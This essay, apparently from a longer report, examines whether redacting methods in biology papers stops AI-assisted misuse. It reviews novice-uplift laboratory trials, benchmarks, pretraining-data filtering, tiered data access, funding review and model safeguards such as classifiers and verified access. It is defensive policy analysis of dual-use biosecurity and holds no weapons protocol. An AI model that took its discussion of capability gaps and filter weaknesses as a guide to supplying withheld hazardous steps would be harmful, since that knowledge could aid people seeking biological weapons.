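In *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk* (2025), a paper for RAND, Roger Brent and Greg McKelvey argue that biosecurity experts rely too heavily on tacit knowledge as a barrier, and that safety assessments wrongly assume weapons development requires it. *Tacit Knowledge and Biosecurity* (2026) summarises their definition of tacit knowledge as knowledge relevant to a technical project that people cannot easily articulate. Once someone has put it into words, it is no longer tacit. Brent and McKelvey therefore propose breaking the supposed barrier into "elements of success",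 such as obtaining materials and performing procedures, and checking whether a model can describe each one.

Brent and McKelvey's main historical case is a Norwegian extremist who made explosives for an attack in 2011. He had no scientific training and learned mostly from the internet, and his notes show him choosing between alternatives and solving unexpected problems. Brent and McKelvey consider his work more complex than handling animal viruses in a laboratory. They also review past efforts to document how scientists construct pathogens. They then talked with three models from 2024 (Llama 3.1 405B, ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) and judged that all three could accurately guide a user through producing a virus.

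The Norwegian case proves that a determined amateur can sometimes succeed at difficult technical work. We can't infer from it how often this happens, because people who try and give up seldom leave a record. The conversations show that the models could produce instructions that two specialists considered accurate, but nobody followed those instructions in a laboratory, so the conversations are evidence about *r*, not *p*.

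Ben Ouagrham-Gormley rejects this way of defining the problem, though she does not name Brent and McKelvey. She argues that people without a background in the field cannot tell whether a model's guidance is correct, and that even flawless instructions need adjusting to local equipment, materials and conditions. She adds that some personal skill is unconscious, so the person who has it could not describe it. She also argues that assessments concentrate on the first stage of a weapons programme and neglect the later ones.

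Part of this dispute is about what "tacit knowledge" covers. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* (2023) follows a common division of it into weak, somatic and communal knowledge. Weak tacit knowledge is what people could write down but usually don't, such as a small adjustment to a standard method. Somatic knowledge is muscle memory, and communal knowledge is spread across people with different expertise. The paper predicted that AI assistants would help with weak and communal knowledge but do little for muscle memory. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley is more doubtful that they would help with communal knowledge. She thinks a team knows more than its members do separately, and that this extra knowledge tends to be lost when the team breaks up. If so, it is hard to see where a model would have learned it.

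Muscle memory may be the easiest of these to acquire. In *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (2026), written for the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak estimate that basic manual techniques take days to learn with supervision and weeks without. They also estimate that learning to run a whole procedure in order takes weeks to months, learning to adapt one to local conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose an undocumented failure takes years of experience. They accept that this last skill is a real barrier for beginners but argue that the simplest routes to misuse do not require it.

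Jia and colleagues argue that basic skills are common, citing the 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences that American institutions awarded in 2022 and the 7,500 students who enter a genetic-engineering competition each year. Most of those people presumably had teachers, but a person working in secret would not, and would also have more trouble finding out why an experiment failed.

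An author can redact only what someone could have written down, so a redacted step is explicit knowledge, the kind a language model is best able to supply.

### What three human studies found

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest laboratory test of these claims on people so far. The research organisation Active Site ran the trial over eight weeks in the summer of 2025 with 153 beginners, mostly undergraduates. About half were randomly assigned to use the internet alone, and the rest could also use leading AI models with the safety filters switched off. Participants attempted five tasks, including growing cells, assembling DNA and producing a harmless virus. Together, the tasks resemble the process of making a virus from its genetic sequence. Participants had an equipped laboratory and a goal for each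 task, but no instructions. The staff who assessed their samples did not know which group had produced them.

In a much smaller pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory, described in *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) asked ten employees with no experience of laboratory biology to make bacteria produce a harmless protein. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* used written questions and programming problems and involved no laboratory work.

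| | Active Site trial | Los Alamos pilot | Computer-based study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 153 | 10 | 57 |
| Comparison | 77 with models, 76 with the internet only | Five with a model, five with the internet only | Ten people alternated between the two conditions, 47 worked under one |
| Models | Leading models of mid-2025, including o3, Gemini 2.5 and Claude Opus 4 | ChatGPT o1 | Several, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4 |
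| Main result | 5.2% with models and 6.6% without completed the three core tasks | Three of five with the model and one of five without finished at the first attempt | People with models were 4.16 times as accurate |
| Uncertainty | 95% interval for the ratio: 0.24 to 2.62 | Too few people to measure the effect | 95% interval for the ratio: 2.63 to 6.87 |

The Active Site trial found no benefit from the models on its main measure. But only nine of the 153 participants succeeded, so the estimate is very uncertain. If the true success rate without a model is 6.6%, the interval corresponds to a success rate of about 1.6% to 17% with a model.

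Subject experts and experienced forecasters had predicted success rates of 12% without models and 27% with them. The 27% figure was far too high, but the trial does not rule out their guess that models would slightly more than double the success rate.

People with models did better on other measures. Among them, 69% completed the cell-growing task, compared with 55% of the others, and they finished it about six days sooner. If models made no difference, a gap this large in completion rates would appear about 6% of the time. When Hong and colleagues pooled all the tasks, they estimated that a model made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This analysis deserves less weight than the planned one because they ran it only after seeing that so few people had completed the tasks.

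The group with models was also ahead at 21 of the 22 intermediate steps the researchers tracked. This is weaker evidence than 21 separate results would be, because anyone who drops out of a task early also misses all its later steps. Still, it suggests that models help beginners get started and get further before they fail.

The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people normally learn it from a mentor, but more than half of the participants managed it with only the internet, which counts against the usual idea of tacit knowledge. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single model. Videos, which Collins's laser builders did not have, can show a movement or the look of a healthy sample without putting either into words.

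In the Los Alamos pilot, the gap narrowed to four of five against three of five after a second attempt. Even if the model had made no difference, there was about a 26% chance of a first-attempt gap at least as large in its favour. Experts also helped participants who got stuck, which may have hidden some of the model's effect.

The computer-based study found a much larger benefit, and novices with models beat experts on three of the four sets of questions for which there were expert scores. The experts, however, had only 15 to 30 minutes per question and could not use a model. The large multiplier also started from a low base. *Novice Uplift?*, a critical commentary, puts accuracy at about 5% without models and 17% with them, so most answers were still wrong. (Those rounded figures imply a ratio nearer 3.4 than 4.16.)

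For one task, the study gave novices the published paper the problem was based on. The researchers say this made the task closer to a comparison of interpreting a paper with and without a model, and that it probably narrowed the gap between the groups. Of all these studies' tasks, this one came closest to testing an AI reader of a particular publication.

None of the three studies compared people who had a complete method with people who had a redacted one. An experiment on redaction would need four groups attempting a harmless procedure, with either full or redacted instructions and either with or without a model. It would also need an easier procedure than Active Site's, because if redaction halved a 6% success rate, researchers would need about 750 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference.

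### Bad advice or unskilled hands?

Some commentators took the Active Site result as confirmation that tacit knowledge stops beginners. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) complicate this in *Why didn’t LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, a later analysis of the participants' conversations and notebooks. The DNA-assembly task they looked at starts with planning. Participants had to choose the right materials and a suitable method, and neither choice requires manual skill.

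In the group with models, 60 people requested materials. The original analysis counted 56 of them as having chosen correctly, but only 12 made the right product, so the others seemed to have failed at the lab work. Rodriguez and colleagues found that many had requested wrong materials along with the correct ones, and had then used the wrong ones. Only 29 had both the right materials and the right method in their last attempt.

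Measured this way, 48% of the 60 planned the task correctly, and 41% of those who did so succeeded at the bench. These percentages are rough equivalents of *r* and *p*. If all 60 had planned correctly and succeeded at the same rate, there would have been about 25 successes instead of 12. The real number would probably have been lower, because the people who planned correctly may also have been more careful at the bench than the others.

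Bad advice was therefore a large part of the problem, as Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about beginners would predict. The models often recommended the wrong things, and the participants could not tell. But bad advice is the part of the problem that better models can fix. Rodriguez and colleagues report that models from 2026 no longer make several of these mistakes and handle poorly worded questions better, and they suggest that a new trial could find more uplift.

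The causes of the remaining failures are less clear. More than half of the people with a workable plan still did not produce the right result, despite having a well-stocked laboratory and unlimited attempts over eight weeks. Some may have lacked manual skill, while others may have poorly understood details that a better model could explain.

### Why test scores run ahead of laboratory results

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, according to METR (2026), an AI-evaluation organisation. In the Active Site trial that summer, beginners with access to o3 and similar models were no more likely to complete the core tasks than beginners without access. METR's account of the trial comes from one of its leaders.

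Hong and colleagues suggest that benchmarks make the models look better than they are because experts write the questions. Those questions use the right technical terms and include the relevant facts, whereas a beginner with a failed experiment has to notice that something is wrong, work out which observations matter and describe them. In the computer-based study, models working alone often scored higher than novices who were using them, so the novices were not getting all the available help even when no laboratory work was involved.

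Active Site's participants had only four hours of training in using models, and 40% of the group with access to models never uploaded an image to one. But heavier use did not predict success at growing cells, so more practice with chatbots might not have been enough. Over the eight weeks, participants with access became less convinced that the models were helping, while those without access became more convinced that they were missing out.

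Models also cannot reliably perceive the laboratory. In early tests for the Los Alamos pilot, a version of ChatGPT that accepted video and sound kept telling people to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers switched to a text-based model, which seemed to solve the problem, but users complained that its long answers slowed their work.

Benchmarks usually score one answer at a time, but a laboratory procedure needs many correct steps in a row, and ambiguous evidence can make it hard to tell which step went wrong. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced a benchmark of 100 routine tasks in November 2026. It makes a related criticism of earlier tests, many of which used charts and images selected for scientific papers, while everyday laboratory work produces failed experiments and conflicting observations.

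A trial may underestimate what a model will eventually make possible. METR points out that participants may be slow to learn how to use a model well, and that it can take months for other people to build useful tools on top of it. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what any evaluation measured and which claims that supports. The Active Site trial supports a claim about beginners using the models of mid-2025, but it is much weaker evidence about a trained biologist using a model from late 2026.

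### Newer models and trained users

Four new frontier models came out while the Active Site trial was running. Participants could use GPT-5 only for about the last two weeks. METR reports that the trial cost $1.9 million and took a team of four more than a year, and recommends running such studies about every six months.

Developers can repeat benchmarks much faster, but benchmarks also become less informative over time. In *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026) found that many benchmark tasks no longer show differences between models. Recent gains were mainly on difficult tasks that the researchers think are more relevant to real risks.

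Results on troubleshooting depend heavily on the test. The UK AI Security Institute reported in 2025 that models had overtaken experts with doctorates at troubleshooting experiments. But in OpenAI's 2026 tests, GPT-5.3 Codex answered 44% of questions correctly on a benchmark about laboratory protocols, against 54% for experts. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) found that OpenAI's latest flagship model was highly capable in biology, but better than earlier models in some respects and worse in others, with no distinct jump.

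AI agents are still weak at choosing the next experiment. In *LabBench*, Reilly, Damon and McKinnon (2026) gave agents the records behind 20 real laboratory decisions and asked them what to do next. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5 each met about 41% of the marking criteria. The agents interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one. The criteria reflect what the laboratory did, so the test may have marked down some reasonable alternatives.

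A one-sentence hint showed that the agents often had the knowledge they needed. Similarly, the astronomy agents had read a correction but did not realise it mattered. The hint result also suggests that a redacted paper could help a model considerably by indicating which line of work succeeded, even if it gives none of the details.

Researchers know least about how AI models affect people who already have laboratory skills. In a 2026 trial that Anthropic described in its system card for Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with doctorates who wrote plans with a model scored 0.64 on average, compared with 0.37 for those with only the internet. The trial was a written exercise, and the graders judged no plan fully workable. METR says that laboratory studies of experts will be much harder to run, because expert teams are difficult to recruit and success at new research is difficult to define. It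 urges researchers to start piloting these studies now.

Automation might eventually make some hand skills unnecessary. *A team of scientists and GPT-5 beat a protein cost benchmark* (Buntz, 2026) describes how OpenAI's GPT-5 helped design and run more than 36,000 harmless experiments with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks. The scientists improved on the previous best result by 40%. Developers are also testing how much laboratory work a model can do by itself. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes an exercise that had GPT-6.2 Astra carry out a workflow in a simulated laboratory with harmless organisms. A simulation leaves out many of the physical problems that defeat beginners, and using a real automated laboratory usually requires its owner's cooperation.

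### Whom the missing step still stops

The second condition for redaction to work is that the reader cannot do the harmful thing without the withheld step. Most complete beginners cannot, but they would probably fail with the step as well. Only about 6% of Active Site's participants completed the core tasks, even though the organisers had supplied the laboratory, the materials and a harmless goal. The organisers also kept the tasks separate, so nobody had to combine them into a working whole.

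The low success rate is less reassuring when many beginners try. *Artificial intelligence and biological misuse* warns that if AI makes laboratory work look more achievable, more people may attempt it, which raises the chance that one succeeds. Obstacles also remain outside the laboratory. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought that even if a future trial found a fivefold uplift, the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak would only double.

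The condition is weak for experts even without AI, because they can often supply the step themselves. It holds best for people with some training, such as graduates who can run standard procedures reliably but could not devise an unfamiliar one. A model that supplies the step would also matter most to these people. None of the three human studies measured this, because all three recruited novices.

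Evidence about the quality of models' advice has gone out of date quickly. The Active Site trial ended in August 2025, and by November 2026 Rodriguez and colleagues were reporting that newer models no longer made several of the most damaging mistakes seen in the trial. Evidence about manual skill should stay current for longer, because people still learn manual skills at about the same speed. An editor deciding today whether to redact a method can therefore still expect most beginners to struggle with the lab work, but should not assume that a model will give them a wrong plan.

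## Publication as training data

A language model can read a paper during a conversation, when a user pastes it in or the model finds it in a search, and the text then affects only that conversation. A developer can also include the paper in the training data, where it slightly changes the model's parameters, the numbers that determine all its answers. Redaction suits the first case because it keeps a particular passage from a particular reader. An ability learned in training may instead come from patterns across thousands of papers or data files, none hazardous on its own, so there may be no passage to remove.

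Weather forecasting works this way. A model trained on decades of station readings can forecast tomorrow's rain well, though nobody could predict it from one station's temperature on a day in 1987. Deleting one reading would make no difference to the forecast, and none looks more important than the rest.

Reviewers who judge publications one at a time will tend to miss this kind of risk. Suppose a model's error is proportional to *N* to the power −0.3, where *N* is the number of datasets it was trained on. With 1,000 datasets, removing any one of them raises the error by about 0.03%, while removing 900 doubles it. A reviewer would correctly find that each dataset hardly mattered and approve all 1,000. By contrast, when ten papers each reveal one step of a procedure, a careful reviewer can at least see the steps.

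Some of the models that worry biosecurity researchers most learn from DNA or protein sequences instead of ordinary text. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) points out that these models cannot infer a user's intent or refuse a request, so most protection has to come from outside the model. One option is to control the training data.

### Graded controls on new pathogen data

*Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, February 2026) proposed that governments sort pathogen data into five Biosecurity Data Levels, based on how much each type of data would probably add to a model's dangerous abilities. *Biological data governance in an age of AI* (Bloomfield, Black and colleagues, 2026) made the case to a wider audience in *Science*.

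They reason that computing power and AI tools are getting easier to obtain, while biological data remains expensive to produce and requires specialist skill. The National Academies' *The Age of AI in the Life Sciences* (2025) expects that biological AI tools will still need large datasets. Good datasets are scarce outside a few areas, according to a summary of that report in *Importance of Data in AI-Enabled Biological Models* (2026). Some early evidence also suggested that withholding data works. The developers of two biological models, ESM3 and Evo 2, left data on certain viruses out of training, and both models did poorly on tasks involving those viruses.

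Level 0 covers the vast majority of biological data and has no restrictions. At level 1, users would go through managed access, and the provider would log their downloads. Level 2 adds checks on who the users are, level 3 requires approval of what they plan to do, and level 4 requires screening in advance. At levels 3 and 4, scientists would run their programs inside a secure computing environment and take out only results that had been checked. Medical researchers already use such environments for patient records, though not for training large AI models.

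The controls would apply only to new data, since nobody can recall what is already online. They would cover private companies as well as government-funded laboratories. An independent board would write the rules, and scientists would get a guaranteed deadline for decisions and a right of appeal.

Bloomfield and colleagues want rules that leave little to personal judgement. They criticise US dual-use policy for asking scientists whether a result is "reasonably anticipated", but their own draft uses the same phrase to define levels 1 to 4. They leave the board to replace the phrase with something more precise, which may be the hardest part of the work.

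More than 100 researchers endorsed data controls in connection with a conference marking 50 years since the 1975 Asilomar meeting on the safety of genetic engineering. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* reports that they endorsed the five-level framework itself, but the two papers describe support only for its general aim.

### Objections from open science

*Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a blog post that otherwise praises the proposal, discusses what might have happened if it had been in force in January 2020. Scientists shared the first genome of the new coronavirus on January 10, before most governments had begun an emergency response. Moderna and BioNTech were choosing vaccine candidates before the World Health Organization declared a pandemic in March. Much of the early laboratory data might have fallen under the proposal's upper levels.

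Bloomfield and colleagues would lift the restrictions during a significant outbreak. But in January 2020 a panel would have had to judge the outbreak significant before anyone knew its scale, and the panel might not yet have met. An automatic exemption for any newly discovered human infection would be faster, but it would release the data when, as the post observes, the biosecurity case for restricting it is strongest.

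Slow access is a problem in ordinary times too. Bloomfield and colleagues acknowledge that committees at the US National Institutes of Health can take months to answer requests for human genetic data, and that scientists have complained of arbitrary decisions. Secure environments are also expensive, so small laboratories would need public money to use them. Badly run controls would worsen the siloing of American biological data, which *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd 2026) describes as already extensive and harmful to research.

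The levels also rest on the assumption that a model can learn an ability only from data closely related to it. If models generalise well enough from unrestricted data, the levels will be in the wrong places and, according to Bloomfield and colleagues, will need to be revised. Because open data crosses borders freely, the scheme will work in the long run only if every country with significant biological laboratories adopts something similar.

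### Leaving material out of training

Controls on new data don't affect papers that are already public. Developers can deal with those by filtering hazardous material out of the training data before they train a model.

*Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper et al., 2025) tested filtering by training several language models from scratch. The models shared a 6.9-billion-parameter design and differed mainly in their training data. One was trained on all the data. For another, the researchers removed every document that contained at least two terms from a list associated with hazardous biology, or 8% to 9% of the documents. For a third, they used a second program to restore some harmless documents that the list had caught. That program added less than 1% to the computation needed for training.

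The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test on biology that is related to weapons but fairly harmless in itself. Always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, compared with 25% for blind guessing, so they dropped questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which a model rated each answer without seeing the others. On that version, the filtered models did no better than chance. On tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model.

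But filtered models could still use hazardous material if someone supplied it. O'Brien and colleagues had Claude 3.7 Sonnet use the abstracts of biology papers to write 1,000 questions that a non-expert would find hard without the abstract but trivial with it. Although filtering had reduced what the models could recall, they answered well when given the abstract.

O'Brien and colleagues suggest that a model adds little in such cases, because a person who can find the text could read it without help. That is probably true when an abstract makes the answer obvious, but a beginner might still need the model to explain a difficult methods section.

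A filtered model given a redacted paper could neither read the removed passage nor recall it from training, so filtering and redaction could reinforce each other. *Deep Ignorance* did not test this combination. Its questions measured knowledge of facts and simple comprehension, so they provide little evidence about whether a filtered model could work out a missing step.

Anthropic reported a smaller effect the same month. In *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025) used a small language model to score documents for hazardous information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, and removed those above a threshold. Accuracy on a test of hazardous knowledge fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. They describe this as a 33% reduction relative to the 25% expected from guessing, but the unfiltered model scored only 8.7 points above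 that level. Harmless abilities did not drop significantly.

The researchers tried to improve the filter by adding a larger model as a second check. That model had been the best at spotting hazardous documents in a set of artificial examples, but when they used it on the real training data, filtering stopped reducing hazardous knowledge and even increased it slightly. The artificial examples may not have resembled real documents closely enough.

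### Small passages in harmless documents

Filters usually keep or remove whole documents, but a model can learn from a few words in an otherwise irrelevant one. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, recall that OpenAI's GPT-2 picked up basic French from English web pages that occasionally quoted a French phrase. They therefore removed individual tokens, which are words or parts of words. Their models were too small to have dangerous abilities, so as a harmless substitute they tried to remove medical knowledge while keeping biology.

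In the largest model tested, with 1.8 billion parameters, the best version of token filtering worked much better than removing whole documents. The token-filtered model predicted medical text no better than an unfiltered model trained with about a seven-thousandth of the computation. With document filtering, the fraction was about a thirtieth. Both methods had more effect on larger models. Token filtering slightly reduced knowledge of biology, the subject closest to the medical material removed.

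Filters for hazardous training data miss some hazardous documents and remove some harmless ones. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the hazardous-biology classifier from *Deep Ignorance* catches 98% of hazardous documents, but only 44% of the documents it flags are hazardous. If a collection contained 100,000 hazardous documents, the classifier would remove 98,000 of them along with about 125,000 harmless ones, and the model would still train on the other 2,000. Those 2,000 matter more as models get better at learning from few examples.

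Shilov and colleagues instead used training to confine a subject to one part of the model, which the developer then deletes. Documents that the classifier missed still tended to affect mainly that part, so labelling errors did less damage than they do in filtering. Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026), in *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, built models with several removable parts, for subjects such as virology and cybersecurity. Across models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, switching a part off had nearly the same effect as filtering. A developer could leave a part on for vetted users, so defenders could keep capabilities that are denied to attackers.

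Filtering also works on specialised biological models. In *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026) trained models on protein sequences and left out different sets of viral proteins, ranging from 0.11% to 4.8% of the data. In one mid-sized model, the widest filter removed 42 times as many entries as the narrowest but had only about 1.6 times the effect on predicting viral proteins. Predictions for other proteins hardly changed. This supports restricting very little data, although the tests measured prediction, not the ability to cause harm. Further training on suitable data can restore much of what filtering removes, so AISI's *Pretraining data filtering in open-weight biological models* (2026) describes the method as effective and selective but "not necessarily durable".

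Outsiders usually cannot tell what a developer has filtered. O'Brien and colleagues found that several leading companies mentioned filtering without saying precisely what they removed or how well it worked. This secrecy could also hide abuse. *The Alignment Community is Unintentionally Building a Censor's Toolkit* (2026) warns that the same methods can suppress historical events or political views, and that anyone who manipulates public data can affect other developers' models without those developers knowing.

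### Inferring what the training data leaves out

Even a filter that removes every explicit statement of a hazardous fact may leave indirect evidence of it in the training data. *Connecting the Dots* (2024) further trained GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on data that implied a fact without stating it. One dataset listed only the distances between an unnamed city and known cities. Afterwards the model could say that the city was Paris, without seeing the distances again or writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5 across the five tasks. Training sometimes worked even when showing a model the same examples in a conversation did not, so a model may infer facts in training that it would miss if given the same data in a conversation.

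*Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a finding that models can describe behaviour they are trained to display, even though nobody has described it to them. In its own experiment, GPT-4o learned descriptions of invented chatbots and could then identify at least one of them from sample answers.

These experiments used tidy data with many hints pointing at one simple fact, whereas scientific papers contain fewer hints, mixed with errors and irrelevant material. The filtering studies suggest that small models could infer only a limited amount. The filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* scored at chance on one version of the test, although they had read a great deal of ordinary science. When Maiwald and colleagues removed data on only some families of viruses, their model got worse mainly at those families, so data on the others had not made up for the loss. But the largest of these models had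 6.9 billion parameters. The leading models of late 2026 are far more capable and may be able to infer facts from the remaining evidence that a small model could not.

### When to remove material before training

Controlling data before release works better than redacting a paper when the danger comes from the data as a whole. Control works best for a large set of new measurements, because few people hold it, it would cost a lot to reproduce and, like the botulinum sequence, it is hard to infer. Redacting the paper that describes such a dataset achieves little if anyone can download the data.

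Filtering training data is most useful for papers that are already public, because their authors can no longer redact them. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works best for precise knowledge found in a small share of documents. But each developer can filter only its own models' training data, and a user can still paste the full text of a paper into a conversation.

When a paper contains a single new step that no other source reveals, redacting that step protects more than filtering training data does, because it keeps the step from people who read the paper and from every future model trained on it, including models whose developers filter nothing. Neither method does much about standard techniques, which appear in so many harmless documents that a developer would have to remove a large part of ordinary biology from the training data to keep a model from learning them.

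## Alternatives to redaction

An author who doesn't trust redaction can control who gets the full text and when. Funders can stop the work before there is anything to publish, and other people can make a complete text harder to act on. Each measure meets some of the four conditions better than redaction does, but usually disadvantages defenders or other scientists.

### Full details for vetted readers

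In October 2025 *Science* published a study of the software that DNA-synthesis companies use to check customers' orders. The researchers, from Microsoft and several partners, had found a weakness in the software and helped fix it. Some of their data and code could still have helped an attacker, so they put that material under managed access.

Microsoft's *When AI Meets Biology* describes a system of tiered access to research material. Researchers apply to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), a nonprofit, and state who they are, where they work and what they want the material for. A committee of biosecurity experts decides on each application. The tiers are based on potential hazard and range from low-risk summaries through sensitive technical data to the most critical software. Successful applicants sign an agreement that includes a promise not to pass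 the material on.

IBBIS can declassify material when the risk falls, and another trusted organisation would take over if IBBIS closed. Microsoft gave IBBIS an endowment to fund the programme permanently.

This system resolves most of the questions that caused the plan for sharing the H5N1 papers to fail in 2012. But it covers only one study, which has a very rich sponsor. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative, a security nonprofit, told the National Academies workshop that such systems are expensive. She thought academics and small start-ups could not afford them without government help.

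Microsoft believes this was the first time a leading journal formally endorsed tiered access. Its account dates from the launch, and no figures on use seem to have appeared since. Without data on how many people have applied, how long they waited and how many the committee refused, it is hard to say whether the system serves defenders well.

Managed access does little to stop people without approval from recovering the withheld details. People who never apply, or whom the committee turns away, can still read the public paper and ask a model to fill in what is missing. Each approved recipient could also leak the details.

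The committee's judgement matters a great deal, and experts often disagree about information hazards. James Diggans, whose company worked with Microsoft on the pilot project, wants a shared vocabulary and formal norms so that reviewers don't "talk past each other". Nick Sofroniew's company, EvolutionaryScale, which makes AI models of proteins, asked its outside reviewers to concentrate on concrete, immediate risks, and they agreed without much trouble. That approach is probably a good one, though it could lead reviewers to neglect what a model might do with the same material in two years.

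Valda Vinson of *Science* raised the problem of fairness. A committee may find it easier to approve a scientist from a famous university than an equally honest one from a small laboratory. She suggested asking scientists with fewer resources to help design the rules.

NTI's *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (2026) extends the approach from papers to software. A tool that helps vaccine developers understand a new virus might also help someone design a more harmful variant. Developers can let people use such a tool remotely without giving them a copy, and can later withdraw access from anyone who abuses it. They cannot withdraw access to a data file or a methods section that someone has already downloaded.

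### Waiting for the fix

Microsoft and its partners also delayed public disclosure until companies had widely adopted fixes, following the model of coordinated disclosure in software. They began the project in late 2023 and worked confidentially for ten months with synthesis companies, biosecurity organisations and policymakers to understand the problem and develop the fixes.

The circumstances suited a delay unusually well because a fix was possible and relatively few organisations had to install it. The industry's main consortium has more than 40 member companies, so the researchers could reach much of the industry privately. A company with millions of software users cannot distribute a fix privately, because a fix that reaches all of them also reaches attackers.

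If authors delay publication, the details have to stay secret only until the defence is ready. Better AI models make outsiders more likely to find the details before then, so the defence has to be ready sooner than it once did. Software researchers have shortened their disclosure deadlines for this reason.

Delay harms science less than permanent redaction, because other researchers can eventually check the work. Even so, some of the people Microsoft consulted wanted full transparency, so that others could reproduce the study and build on it. Microsoft kept the most sensitive material under managed access even after the fixes were in place, so it evidently did not think delay alone was enough.

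Delay offers much less for a method with no defence in prospect.

### Deciding before the experiment

If redaction may fail, the safest time to prevent a hazardous disclosure is before the method exists.

Researchers also have a practical reason to consider harms early, because journal editors can't redact papers that are never submitted to them. Anthony Gitter, of the University of Wisconsin–Madison, told the National Academies workshop that many developers of biological AI tools don't care about journals and post their work online instead. Gitter favours openness by default, but thought that researchers should consider long before publication whether some work is too harmful to do at all.

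In 2024 NTI launched the Bio Funders Compact, which encourages governments, foundations and venture capitalists to review biosecurity risks before they award money. Yassif argued that the compact can catch risks that existing rules miss, especially outside the United States. The US government's 2026 policy also applies at the funding stage, but private investors can join the compact without waiting for a law.

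In a RAND working paper, Atanda and colleagues recommend reviews before, during and after a project. The lead scientist and the organisation's managers each have a role, and an independent body checks their judgements. Repeating the review makes sense because a project can become more hazardous as it goes on. The framework still relies heavily on self-regulation, which they acknowledge can fall short. A scientist who wants to finish a project is less impartial than an outsider about whether to stop it.

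The main objection is that people are bad at predicting what research will find. Diggans pointed out that reviewers often can't settle a disagreement about a computer-generated design, because the only conclusive test would be to make the dangerous thing. One workshop participant replied that uncertainty should not prevent a decision. The participant argued that if experts thought a project had a 50% chance of producing a virus worse than any in existence, they should stop it without testing whether they were right. Few real proposals come with such a clear estimate of the risk.

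Héctor García Martín, of Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory, added that scientists get worse at predicting the behaviour of new proteins if nobody does the experiments. He suggested doing risky ones under strict controls in government facilities. That would preserve the knowledge, but someone would still have to decide who could see the results.

Reviews can also be slow and cover the wrong projects. Atanda and colleagues say slow, opaque procedures made earlier US guidance hard to put into practice, and report that NSABB admitted the old policies caught only a small fraction of relevant work. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards, strengthen each institution's research oversight committees, and remove red tape for low-risk projects. Biosafety rules mainly concern accidents, but the same committees could also consider what a project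 might reveal.

When a funder refuses a project, there is no paper for an AI reader to complete. But defenders don't get the results either, and another group may do the same work with other funding. A public refusal could show that group which experiment alarmed the reviewers, so funders need to be careful how they explain their decisions.

### Limiting what a model will do

Companies that run AI models can limit how much their models help with papers that are already public. The simplest method is to train a model to refuse certain requests. They can also add classifiers, smaller AI systems that check requests and answers for forbidden content.

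Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) shows how restricting a model's answers can also affect legitimate users. Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 with a classifier that detected almost all biology questions and sent them to Claude Opus 5, which is less capable in biology. This affected many people with ordinary questions about health or coursework. An update in August 2026 reduced the number of switches by about 85% in Anthropic's tests. Questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still went to Opus 5, so professional biologists could not yet use Fable 5 for their research.

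Some of those biologists are the defenders who might need a missing step. *Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) explains why a better classifier can't fully solve this problem. The same request can be harmless or harmful depending on who makes it and why, and a system given only the request can't reliably distinguish the two. A student trying to replicate a paper and someone trying to misuse it may ask the same question about its methods section.

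Wybitul proposes giving sensitive help only to verified users. In *Know your scientist*, Feldman, Feldman and Anton (2026) propose a version for biological AI tools, based on banks' checks against money laundering. Universities and other research institutions would vouch for their own scientists and be responsible for vetting them, while the companies hosting the tools would also check outputs and monitor use. This leaves the decision to people who may know the applicant, but it would presumably be hardest on independent researchers, who have no institution to vouch for them.

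Anthropic has a verification programme that gives life-science professionals access to some of its models with more permissive safeguards. This is managed access to a model instead of a document. It could help defenders reconstruct a redacted step while making the same task harder for people outside the programme.

Such controls can change without a paper's author knowing. SecureBio's *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes a test with 542 biology prompts in three groups: topics that models should refuse to discuss with anyone, topics suitable for verified researchers, and topics open to everyone. SecureBio began running the test regularly because it had found that one model could respond differently to the same prompts on different days. Between October 6 and November 5, 2026, most models from the ten developers it tracked were steady, but the share of harmless prompts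 that one Anthropic model answered rose from about 37% to 57%.

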